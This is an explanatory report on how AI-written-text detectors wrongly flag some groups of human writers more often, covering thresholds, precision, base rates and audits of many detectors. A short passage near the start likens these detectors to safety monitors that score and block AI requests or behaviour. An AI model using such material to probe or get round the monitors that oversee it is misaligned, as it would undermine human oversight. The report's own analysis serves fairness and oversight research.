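# Unequal error rates in AI-content detectors and lessons for classifier-based oversight

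## What is an AI-content detector, and what does it mean for its errors to be unequal?

An AI-content detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a machine produced a given text, image or recording. Most of the research concerns text, and most of that followed the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People are poor at recognizing machine-written text unaided. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment in which human readers did only slightly better than chance, even though the language models of the time were crude. Machine writing has since become common. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector called GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program that forbids AI use. In the 2025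 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written.

A detector has unequal errors when it wrongly flags human work, or misses machine work, more often for one group than for another. Much of the evidence is about non-native English writers, but error rates can differ as sharply between kinds of text as between groups of people. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tuned a simple detector to wrongly flag about 5% of short human passages across three collections combined. It flagged 13.2% of the passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from a news collection.

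### A score, a threshold and an action

Ghosal and colleagues define a detector as a function D that gives a text *s* a numerical score. If D(*s*) reaches a threshold δ, the detector classifies the text as machine-made. This definition covers detectors that work after the fact, on text with no record of its origin. In watermarking, by contrast, the developer of a language model plants a statistical pattern in the model's output, so the method works only if the developer cooperates.

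The choice of threshold is a matter of policy. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, changed its threshold on 8 July 2024 to avoid false positives. Since then, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide for teaching staff, Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number for essays with an AI score below 20%, and highlights no passages in them.

After a detector flags a text, an instructor may ignore the flag, talk to the student, or open a misconduct case. The instructor has little evidence to go on, because a detector returns a label and a number, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that people often misread the number as the detector's degree of certainty.

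A safety monitor is a classifier that checks what people ask of an AI system or what the system does. It has the same three parts as an AI-content detector. It scores how dangerous the request or behavior looks, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers an action, such as blocking the reply or sending the exchange to a human reviewer. The error rates defined below also apply to safety monitors, with "dangerous" in place of "AI-made".

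### Three families of text detector

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To compute log-perplexity, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that did come next, averages over the text's *L* tokens, and flips the sign:

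log PPL = −(1/*L*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of this. A text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard to predict, on average, as a series of draws from 20 equally likely tokens.

Token-statistics detectors use perplexity or a related measure, such as how highly the model ranked each token among likely next tokens. They flag predictable text as AI-written, because language models tend to produce text that other language models can predict. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows how this method can miss AI text. In its example, GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair to anyone who hasn't seen the request, so the response has high perplexity and looks human. The detectors can also wrongly flag human writing, because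 some people write predictable prose.

Comparison detectors correct for this by measuring a text's perplexity against a baseline. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a "cross-perplexity", which measures how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other on the same text. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio. Binoculars classifies text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. DetectGPT, an earlier comparison detector, takes its baseline from slightly altered copies of the passage.

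Trained classifiers learn from large collections of texts labelled as human or machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial products, says the commercial detector Pangram works this way and does not use perplexity. Pangram's makers report that they repeatedly retrain it on human-written texts it is likely to misclassify. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

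The choice of detector can greatly affect how many texts are flagged. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The four token-statistics detectors flagged nearly every manuscript, Binoculars flagged almost none, and the three trained classifiers flagged 17%, 88% and 93%. Park and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the detectors, because the rates depend on how they converted the scores and where they set the cut-off. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 might still separate human from machine text tolerably well at 0.99.

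### What moving the threshold does

At a given threshold, a detector has a false positive rate, which is the share of human-made items it flags, and a detection rate, which is the share of AI-made items it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a user who raises it to reduce false positives may also miss more AI-made items.

Raising the threshold to avoid false positives lowers the detection rate by varying amounts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and machine-written counterparts. When they raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, and its detection rate on text from Claude Opus 4 fell from 98.8% to 97.1%. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% throughout, presumably because few of its scores lie between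 the extremes.

The trade-off between catching AI text and avoiding false flags was worse in the admissions data. GPTZero labels documents "AI", "mixed" or "human" and attaches a level of confidence. Isley and colleagues counted only "AI" verdicts with high confidence, a rule that flagged 0.7% of the 2020 applicants, all of whom were presumably innocent. When they also accepted "mixed" verdicts and any level of confidence, the figure rose to 6.4%. The same change raised the share of 2025 applicants flagged from 56% to 76%. The false positive rate also depends on whether one counts essays or applicants. Under the strict rule, about 0.1% of the 2020 essays were falsely flagged, but each applicant submitted five essays and so had five chances of a false flag.

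Because false accusations do the most damage, Hans and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the false positive rate at a very low level and then report how much machine text a detector still catches. Many papers report averages over all thresholds, which can hide poor performance at strict thresholds, the only ones a university could responsibly use.

Even a carefully chosen threshold does not carry its false positive rate with it to every text. Many scores are averages over tokens, and averages over few tokens scatter more widely. Janga and Zhan derive the consequence. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are *n*₀ tokens long. If the average human score does not change with length, then at length *n* the rate becomes

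1 − Φ(*z* · √(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the point that leaves α in its upper tail. A 1% rate at 200 tokens turns into 5.0% at 100 tokens and 12.2% at 50. Binoculars roughly follows the formula: with a threshold set for 5% at 200 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29.4% of human passages of 10 tokens. A detector using plain log-likelihood moved the opposite way, to 1.0%, because short human passages score lower on it to begin with. So two honest students, one handing in a page and the other a two-line answer, can face very different risks from the same detector at the same setting.

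### Ten thousand essays

An instructor looking at a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are actually AI-made. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all items in the group that are AI-made.

A hypothetical university receives 8,000 essays from native writers and 2,000 from non-native writers. AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group. The detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1% for native writers and 5% for non-native writers.

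| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| AI-written | 800 | 200 |
| Human-written | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Rightly flagged (80% of AI-written) | 640 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% and 5% of human-written) | 72 | 90 |
| All flags | 712 | 250 |
| Precision | 90% | 64% |

Non-native writers submitted a fifth of the essays but received 90 of the 162 false flags, or 56%. One in ten flags on native writers' essays is wrong, compared with more than one in three on non-native writers' essays. The detector's overall false positive rate is 1.8%, which sounds low and doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

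These figures depend heavily on the base rate. If AI had written only 2% of the essays in each group, the same detector's precision would drop to 62% for native writers and 25% for non-native writers. If instead AI had written 10% of native writers' essays and 30% of non-native writers' essays, precision would be nearly equal, at 90% and 87%, but an honest non-native writer would still be five times as likely to be falsely flagged. Equal precision and equal false positive rates are different criteria, and they can conflict.

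Even vendors confuse the two measures. Turnitin has given its "sentence-level false positive rate" as around 4%, and explained this as a 4% likelihood that a sentence highlighted as AI-written was written by a human. That is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision. In the example above, the false positive rate for non-native writers is 5%, but 36% of their flags are wrong.

### How researchers know that a text is human

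To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts they can be sure people wrote. They usually rely on when the text was written. Park and colleagues treat manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human because ChatGPT was released only near the end of that period, and Jabarian and Imas used human passages from before 2020. Isley and colleagues could use the 2022 admissions cycle because its deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

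The method is sound, but it measures errors on the way people wrote several years ago, and writing habits may have changed since. One of the trained classifiers that Park and colleagues tested flagged 92.7% of the unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT and 96.4% of those from 2023 onwards. Some of the rise may be correct detection of AI use and some may be new errors on human prose, but we can't tell from the dates how much is due to each.

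A detector that flags no human texts in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. Epoch AI, for example, gave Pangram and GPTZero 495 human passages from before 2022, and neither flagged any. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of human texts, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and gave 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for samples larger than 30.

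Under the rule, the true rate for the 495 passages could be as high as about 0.6%. Epoch AI's sample had 165 passages in each of three genres, so the limit for a single genre, such as fiction or scientific writing, is 1.8%. Even these limits are somewhat too low, because the passages came from 99 authors, with five from each. If an author's passages all tended to pass or fail together, the effective sample would be closer to 99 and the limit closer to 3%. The blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram flagged none of 278 student responses from real coursework that predated ChatGPT, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1%.

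The rule matters most for small groups, which are often the ones at issue. A vendor who tests 60 essays by non-native writers and finds no false positives has not ruled out the 5% rate in the example above. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes 300 essays from that group with no false positives, regardless of the size of the rest of the sample.

### Flagged, wrongly flagged and accused

Discussions of detector bias often confuse how often a detector flags a group, how often it flags the group wrongly, and how often someone accuses the group's members of cheating. The admissions study distinguishes them. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. That gap alone could come from biased errors or from a real difference in AI use. Isley and colleagues checked applications from before ChatGPT and found no sign that the detector wrongly flagged international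 applicants more often. The comparison rests on few cases, because the detector flagged only about 1% of applicants in those years, but an error rate that low could not produce a gap of 31 percentage points, so most of the gap must come from a real difference in AI use.

None of those flags led to an accusation, because the admissions office never screened essays with a detector. Elsewhere, the number of accusations depends on who runs the software, whose work they check, and what they do with the result. Suppose instructors in the 10,000-essay example talk to every student the detector has wrongly flagged. They drop half of the cases against native writers but only a third of those against non-native writers, who may find it harder to argue their side in English. That leaves 36 false accusations against native writers and 60 against non-native writers. The detector's false positive rate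 was five times as high for non-native writers, but their rate of false accusation is nearly seven times as high. Even if the detector's error rates were equal, the same process could produce unequal rates of false accusation.

People can also lose out without being flagged or accused. The admissions officers read the essays themselves and could tell AI writing from human writing better than chance, though much less accurately than commercial detectors. After adjusting for roughly 400 characteristics of each application, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points.

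## Which people are wrongly flagged most often, and by how much?

Wrongful flagging is best documented for non-native English writers. In a 2023 test of seven public detectors, the false positive rate was 56 percentage points higher on their essays than on those of American schoolchildren. Detectors that a testing company built for its own exam showed no measurable gap. The evidence is thinner for speakers of some dialects, Asian American and Native American students, older writers and autistic people. For all these groups, the size of the gap depends heavily on the detector and the threshold.

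### TOEFL essays in 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven public detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

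The detectors tended to make the same mistakes. If the seven had erred independently at these rates, all of them would have flagged the same TOEFL essay in about three cases at most. An instructor who checks a flag with a second detector therefore gets weaker confirmation than it seems.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.8%, and only one essay was now flagged by all seven detectors. In the opposite experiment, ChatGPT simplified the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. That rise is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays, so some of the new flags were arguably correct. The fall for the TOEFL essays is clearer evidence that plain vocabulary was causing false flags, since machine editing should have raised the rate.

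Sampling error can't account for the gap of 56 percentage points, although critics often object that the sample was small. For a single detector that flags 61% of 91 essays, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in much more than their first language. The eighth-graders were about 13 or 14 years old and wrote on different tasks, and their essays came from a different collection. The TOEFL essays also came from one forum in one country. The vocabulary experiment partly avoids this problem by comparing each essay with an altered version of itself, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between writers of the same age doing the same task.

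The detectors are also old. Liang and colleagues tested them in March 2023 and note that most relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two of the seven were free tools that OpenAI and the education nonprofit Quill withdrew that summer, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

### Detectors built for a single exam

Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li (2024) looked for the same bias in essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. They worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs both the GRE and the TOEFL. They trained their own detectors on 10,000 essays by real test takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, covering 50 writing tasks. The detectors combined perplexity with linguistic features, such as grammatical errors and word length, from ETS's essay-scoring software. The best detector was almost 100% accurate on essays not used in training and showed no evidence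 of bias against non-native speakers. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) summarizes the study.

Accuracy that high limits how far a group's error rate can exceed the average, though much less for small groups. If a detector wrongly flags a share ε of all human essays, and a group wrote a share *s* of the human essays, the group's false positive rate can be at most ε/*s*. With an overall rate of 0.5%, a group that wrote a quarter of the essays can't have a rate above 2%, but a group that wrote 1% of them could have a rate of 50%.

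Zu and colleagues also built their own detectors for an English proficiency test, whose takers are presumably mostly non-native writers. Test takers had ten minutes to write at least 100 words. Detectors based on a fine-tuned language model wrongly flagged between one and nine of the 1,000 human essays held out for testing, depending on the training data. Simpler classifiers flagged between 14 and 41. These rates, from 0.1% to 4.1%, are far below the 61% that public detectors averaged on TOEFL essays. However, Zu and colleagues did not compare groups of test takers, and they leave fairness to later work.

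The ETS detectors had a large advantage because they learned from essays by the same kinds of people on the same tasks. A classifier trained on thousands of genuine exam essays can probably tell a second-language writer's plain prose from a machine's, even if both have low perplexity. Few schools could reproduce these conditions for ordinary coursework. Hao (2026) himself notes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that exams have fixed questions, supervised writing and a large stock of authentic answers, and he considers accurate detection outside such settings an unsolved problem.

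Hao, who co-wrote the GRE study, argues that Liang and colleagues' small dataset is a poor reason to ban detectors, and compares a ban to outlawing cars because of accidents. ETS has an interest in detectors that work, but Hao also grants that error rates may differ across demographic groups and for second-language writers. The two studies are compatible, since public detectors in early 2023 wrongly flagged many essays by non-native writers, and a developer with the right training data can avoid this.

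Even a purpose-built detector needs regular retraining, because new language models write differently. In Zu and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier trained on essays from GPT-3.5 missed 522 of 1,000 essays from GPT-4. Training on essays from only one of the two models did not increase false flags on human essays. But each retraining produces a new classifier, to which an earlier finding of no bias may not apply.

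### Why accuracy can mislead

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025), a larger study of learners' writing, seems to find bias in all ten detectors it tested. The writer's level of English made a statistically significant difference to each detector's accuracy. The study used 5,138 essays from a collection of Asian learners' English, which includes a small group of native speakers, and 61,656 essays in which 12 language models imitated those writers.

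Accuracy, however, combines errors on human essays with errors on machine-written ones. Each human essay had 12 machine-written counterparts, so human essays made up less than 8% of the texts in every group. A detector could wrongly flag every human essay in a group and lose less than 8 percentage points of accuracy. The study therefore mostly measures how well detectors catch machine imitations of learners' writing.

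Binoculars, the comparison detector described earlier, was more accurate on texts by or imitating people who had learned English as a foreign language (94.8%) than on texts by or imitating native speakers (89.8%), though only 73 of the 2,569 human writers were native speakers.

### Sixteen detectors and 41,743 school essays

The broadest audit of school writing is *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), from the voice-security company Pindrop. It tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The data record each student's gender and race or ethnicity, whether the school classed the student as an English-language learner, and whether the student was economically disadvantaged. Comparing many students from similar schools on similar tasks removes much of the mismatch in the TOEFL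 comparison.

Length and predictability could still differ between groups. Stowe and colleagues note that the developers of one detector, Ghostbuster, had found worse results on learners' essays but could not tell whether language or length was responsible. They therefore fitted a logistic regression for each detector, which estimates the probability *p* that the detector gets an essay wrong:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·gender + *b*₂·race + *b*₃·learner status + *b*₄·economic status + *b*₅·perplexity + *b*₆·length

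The coefficient *b*₃ measures how learner status changes the odds of an error among essays of equal perplexity and length by otherwise similar students. It doesn't measure whether learners face more false flags overall. If a detector wrongly flags learners more often because their prose is more predictable, the regression attributes that part of the gap to perplexity rather than to learner status.

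With 16 detectors and four attributes there were 64 comparisons. Stowe and colleagues highlighted a comparison only if it passed two tests:

- The coefficient had to be statistically significant at a level of 0.01 divided by 64. This strict level allows for the number of comparisons.
- The attribute had to account for more than 5% of the regression's explanatory power, according to a method called dominance analysis.

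Of the 64 comparisons, 47 passed the significance test, but only 12 passed both tests. Of those 12, five were for economic status, four for learner status, two for race and one for gender. Significance was easy to reach with so many essays. For a detector that flags about 30% of them, a gap of roughly 2 percentage points between learners and other students would be significant in a simple comparison.

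The figure of 12 does not count large gaps, however. Dominance analysis measures an attribute's share of what the regression explains, which can be small even when the gap is wide. Ghostbuster's average score was 0.10 higher for girls' essays than for boys', but this result failed the second test. The learner-status result for a version of the detector BiScope passed that test with a gap of only 0.016.

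#### Learners and poorer students

Without any adjustment, 12 of the 16 detectors gave learners' essays a higher average score than other students' essays. The gap was below 0.05 for nine of them and above 0.13 for the other three, which were all weak detectors. Stowe and colleagues measured a detector's quality by the probability that it scores a random AI text above a random human one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Those three detectors scored 0.67, 0.48 and 0.26 on this measure. Desklib, the best at 0.99, had a gap of 0.001.

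Across the 16 detectors, those that performed better tended to make errors that depended less on the regression's predictors (a correlation of −0.49). Six did worse than guessing on essays like these. Detectors that inaccurate are unfit for use on students, and their biases are weak evidence about the biases of competent detectors.

Economic status had no consistent effect. Nine detectors gave higher scores to better-off students' essays and seven to poorer students' essays. According to the paper's abstract, detectors are less likely to flag economically disadvantaged students, but this is true of only a slim majority of the detectors. Three of the five highlighted results disadvantaged better-off students, and two disadvantaged poorer ones.

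#### Race, and race combined with learner status

Splitting the students into smaller groups changed the results. Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than the rest of the essays, while only one flagged essays by White learners significantly more often. Stowe and colleagues conclude that the effect falls disproportionately on non-White students. Sample size may explain part of the difference. With 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, a gap for White learners had to be nearly three times as large to reach significance. Still, three detectors had large gaps for non-White learners, between 0.10 and 0.16.

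Most detectors were also more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag essays by Black students. The gaps were modest (the largest was 0.10 for Asian and Pacific Islander students), and a few detectors showed the reverse. In a 2023 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, however, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report being falsely accused of using AI. Detector errors like those Stowe and colleagues measured would not produce that pattern.

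#### Thresholds no university would choose

Stowe and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the point where it wrongly flags human texts as often as it misses AI texts. This treats the detectors alike but produces many false flags. The precision and detection rates in their benchmark imply that Desklib wrongly flags about 2% of human texts, Binoculars about 12% and Ghostbuster about 34%.

The gaps would change at a stricter threshold. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 20% of the first group's human texts flags 29% of the second group's. A stricter threshold that flags 1% of the first group's texts flags 2.1% of the second's. The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1, but the ratio of the second group's rate to the first's rises from about 1.5 to 2.1. A gap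 measured at a loose threshold can therefore overstate the number of extra false flags under a strict policy and understate the ratio between the groups' rates.

#### Human judges

Three people who work in deepfake detection also classified samples of the essays, mixed with imitations by a language model. They did no better than chance, getting between 45% and 53% right, and showed no statistically significant bias. But each judged only 231 to 318 texts. If half were human-written, a gap between two groups would have needed to be about 20 percentage points to be significant at the level used. One judge's results differed by 18 points between better-off and poorer students. The experiment is too small to show that people are fairer than software, as Stowe and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite Mink and colleagues (2024), who found significant bias when people tried to spot fake social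 media profiles.

### Dialect and age

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more kinds of writing. The researchers work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own AI detector. They collected 208,166 human texts from 41 groups, paired each with an AI-written version, and ran four public detectors on both versions at default thresholds.

Basu and colleagues report their main results for human texts as recall, which here means the share of those texts that a detector correctly classifies as human. The false positive rate is one minus this recall, so Desklib's recall of 0.20 for messages in African American Vernacular English means that it wrongly flagged 80% of them. These results are easy to misread because most research on detectors uses "recall" to mean the detection rate.

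The following rates come from their figures for short messages in three kinds of English. Singlish is the colloquial English of Singapore. ZipPy is a detector that measures how well a text compresses alongside known AI writing.

| Detector | Messages | Standard American | Singlish | African American Vernacular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | Human, wrongly flagged | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| Desklib | AI-written, flagged | 88% | 67% | 66% |
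| E5 | Human, wrongly flagged | 3% | 65% | 29% |
| E5 | AI-written, flagged | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| ZipPy | Human, wrongly flagged | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| ZipPy | AI-written, flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Desklib and E5 both wrongly flagged human messages in the two dialects more often than those in Standard American English. In the dialects, they also flagged human messages more often than AI imitations, so a flag was evidence that a person had written the message. ZipPy's false positive rates were low and nearly equal only because it flagged almost nothing. An audit that reported only false positives would make ZipPy look like the fairest of the three.

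The table omits the fourth detector, Radar, because its published results conflict. The results for AI-written messages imply that Radar also flagged nearly all the human messages, but the results for human messages show that it flagged between 28% and 75% of them.

We can't tell from these rates how much of the gap is due to dialect, because the three sets of messages came from different collections, including social media posts and text messages. A fairer test would compare messages that match in length, subject and source. The results do show that default thresholds can fail completely on short, informal writing.

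The benchmark also includes school essays from one of the collections that Stowe and colleagues used. Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of English-language learners' essays and 15% of other students' essays, a gap of 8 percentage points. Stowe and colleagues found almost no gap for Desklib, most likely because they had tuned its threshold on similar essays, which brought its false positive rate down to about 2%. Basu and colleagues kept the default threshold. The two teams may also have used different versions of the software. Either way, a person who installs a detector and leaves its settings alone may get a much larger gap than the one measured in an audit of the same detector.

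Desklib's widest racial gap was for American Indian and Alaska Native students. It wrongly flagged 35% of their essays, compared with 14% of White students' essays, but the data included only 184 pairs of texts for this group. Stowe and colleagues studied 208 essays from the same group and found a gap of 0.04 in the same direction. That gap was not statistically significant, but they warn that their sample was too small to rule out bias.

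Researchers have studied age less than language or race. On blog posts, Desklib's false positive rate rose from 8% for teenagers to 12% for bloggers in their twenties, 14% for those in their thirties and 20% for those in their forties. This comparison is better than the one for dialects because all the posts came from one collection, with about 5,000 in each age group. Desklib also flagged more of the AI-written versions of older bloggers' posts, 62% for those in their forties against 49% for teenagers. It seems to rate the style or subjects of older bloggers as more AI-like, whether a person or an AI wrote the post.

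### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and some blame a formal or formulaic writing style. Chambers and Kelley tested this explanation in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They ran all the posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2 text.

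The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per thousand posts. After adjusting for perplexity, word length and other features, they found that the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

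Nobody knows which of the writers were autistic, and both the autism forums and the general forums include autistic and non-autistic people. If this mixing is unrelated to how people write, it makes the measured gap smaller than the true one. For example, if 80% of the autism-forum writers and 10% of the general-forum writers were autistic, the measured gap would be 70% of the true gap, so a measured gap of 0.5 points would correspond to a true gap of about 0.7.

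Other weaknesses could push the result either way. The forums differ in subject as well as membership, and some posts date from as late as 2024, so AI may have written a few of them. The study also covers only one detector, which was already outdated. Posts from the autism forums had no lower perplexity than the others, so low perplexity, the usual explanation for false flags on non-native writers, does not explain the result here.

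### Faces and voices

According to Stowe and colleagues, researchers have studied bias more in detectors of synthetic video and audio than in text detectors. They cite Liu and colleagues (2025) on racial bias in detecting forged images, Katamneni, Nadimpalli and Rattani (2024) on demographic fairness in audio and video detectors, and Ju and colleagues (2024) on making deepfake detectors fairer. The error rates of text detectors don't apply to these systems, because a recording directly captures skin tone, accent or a speech impairment, while a text holds only indirect traces of its author's background. To measure how often a detector wrongly flags people from each group, auditors therefore need genuine recordings of them.

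## Have newer commercial detectors closed the gap?

On ordinary prose of a few hundred words, the best commercial detectors now wrongly flag well under 1% of human texts. Tests by two of the companies, Pangram and Turnitin, also show almost no difference in this rate between native and non-native English writers. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 did much worse, wrongly flagging 61% of TOEFL essays on average. However, independent researchers have rarely compared error rates across groups of writers, and the low average rates don't hold for short texts or for human drafts polished with AI.

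### Independent tests of overall error rates

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source detector from 2020 trained on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human-written passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four recent language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

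The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. The commercial detectors' highest rates in any genre were 0.8% for Pangram, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero. But the open-source detector was very old, so these results don't show that commercial detectors are better than open ones in general. Another publicly available detector, Desklib, separated human from AI school essays almost perfectly in the audit by Stowe and colleagues.

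These figures somewhat understate every detector's errors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector in each genre using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a customer would have no way of knowing to use those values. The choice of threshold mattered most for Originality.ai. With tuned thresholds it missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre, but with a threshold of 0.5 for every genre it missed 37% of them.

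Epoch AI instead used each product's default verdict, as most customers would. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages. Sixteen of those were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, though their true rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. All three detectors caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which a model had imitated a particular author's style.

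*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a much larger sample. It ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from an early control period, when there should have been almost no AI writing. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or 8%. Allowing for chance, Pangram probably flags fewer than 0.04% of such pages.

### How a policy cap works

Detectors score texts on different scales, so a threshold of 0.9 may be strict for one and lenient for another. Jabarian and Imas therefore compare detectors at the same false positive rate, which they call a policy cap. An institution would apply it as follows:

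1. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate α, such as 0.5%.
2. Run the detector on texts known to be human.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which the detector flags no more than a share α of them. With 1,992 passages, a cap of 0.5% allows about ten false flags.
4. Run the detector on AI-written texts and count how many score below that threshold. These are the misses.
5. Repeat this for each detector and compare the misses.

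The ranges below cover the four language models.

| Detector | AI text missed at a 0.5% cap | AI text missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Open-source detector | over 99% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram can meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. The result for Pangram is strong, but GPTZero's failure is less serious than it looks because it depends on a few passages. GPTZero seems to have given its maximum score to about 14 human passages. Any threshold that catches AI passages with that score also flags those 14, and the cap allows only ten false flags, so GPTZero can meet it only by flagging nothing. If four or five of those passages had scored lower, GPTZero would have met the cap and caught at least 97% of the AI text. Given 14 false flags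 in 1,992 human passages, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The procedure also produces as many false flags as the cap allows. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI text. To reach the cap, Jabarian and Imas had to lower the threshold, which added about ten false flags and slightly reduced the misses. A university worried about false accusations would do better to keep the threshold at 0.5.

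Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on the rate of false flags, but their sample of 1,992 passages is too small to confirm that a detector meets it. A single false flag in that sample is already a rate of 0.05%. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts without one false flag.

A detector can meet a cap on its overall error rate and still exceed that cap for some groups of authors. Jabarian and Imas don't report results by group. An institution could require the detector to meet the cap in every group rather than only overall.

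### The companies' own figures on non-native writers

Pangram and Turnitin have both published error rates for non-native writers. Pangram's are in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, by its founders, Emi and Spero (2024). The Turnitin figures below come from the company's white paper on the second version of its detector (Turnitin, 2024).

| Company's own test | Writers | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
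|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | TOEFL essay writers | 91 | 0% |
| Pangram | English learners in grades 8–12 | 3,907 | 0% |
| Pangram | Undergraduates learning English at Asian universities | 5,600 | 0.09% |
| Turnitin | English learners | about 9,000 for both groups together | 0.86% |
| Turnitin | Native writers | (included above) | 0.87% |

The 91 TOEFL essays are the ones Liang and colleagues used. They are weak evidence on their own, because a detector with a true rate of 3% could easily flag none of them. The two larger collections are much better evidence. Pangram flagged none of the 3,907 essays in one, which implies a rate below 0.08%, and 0.09% of the 5,600 in the other, or five essays. Emi and Spero kept the TOEFL essays out of Pangram's training data, but they don't state whether they did the same with the other two collections. If Pangram had trained on some of those essays, its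 error rate on them would be lower than on essays it hadn't seen.

Emi and Spero also report that a competitor, GPTZero, still flagged seven of the TOEFL essays (7.7%) with its updated model of October 2023, or one (1.1%) if "possible AI content" counts as a human verdict.

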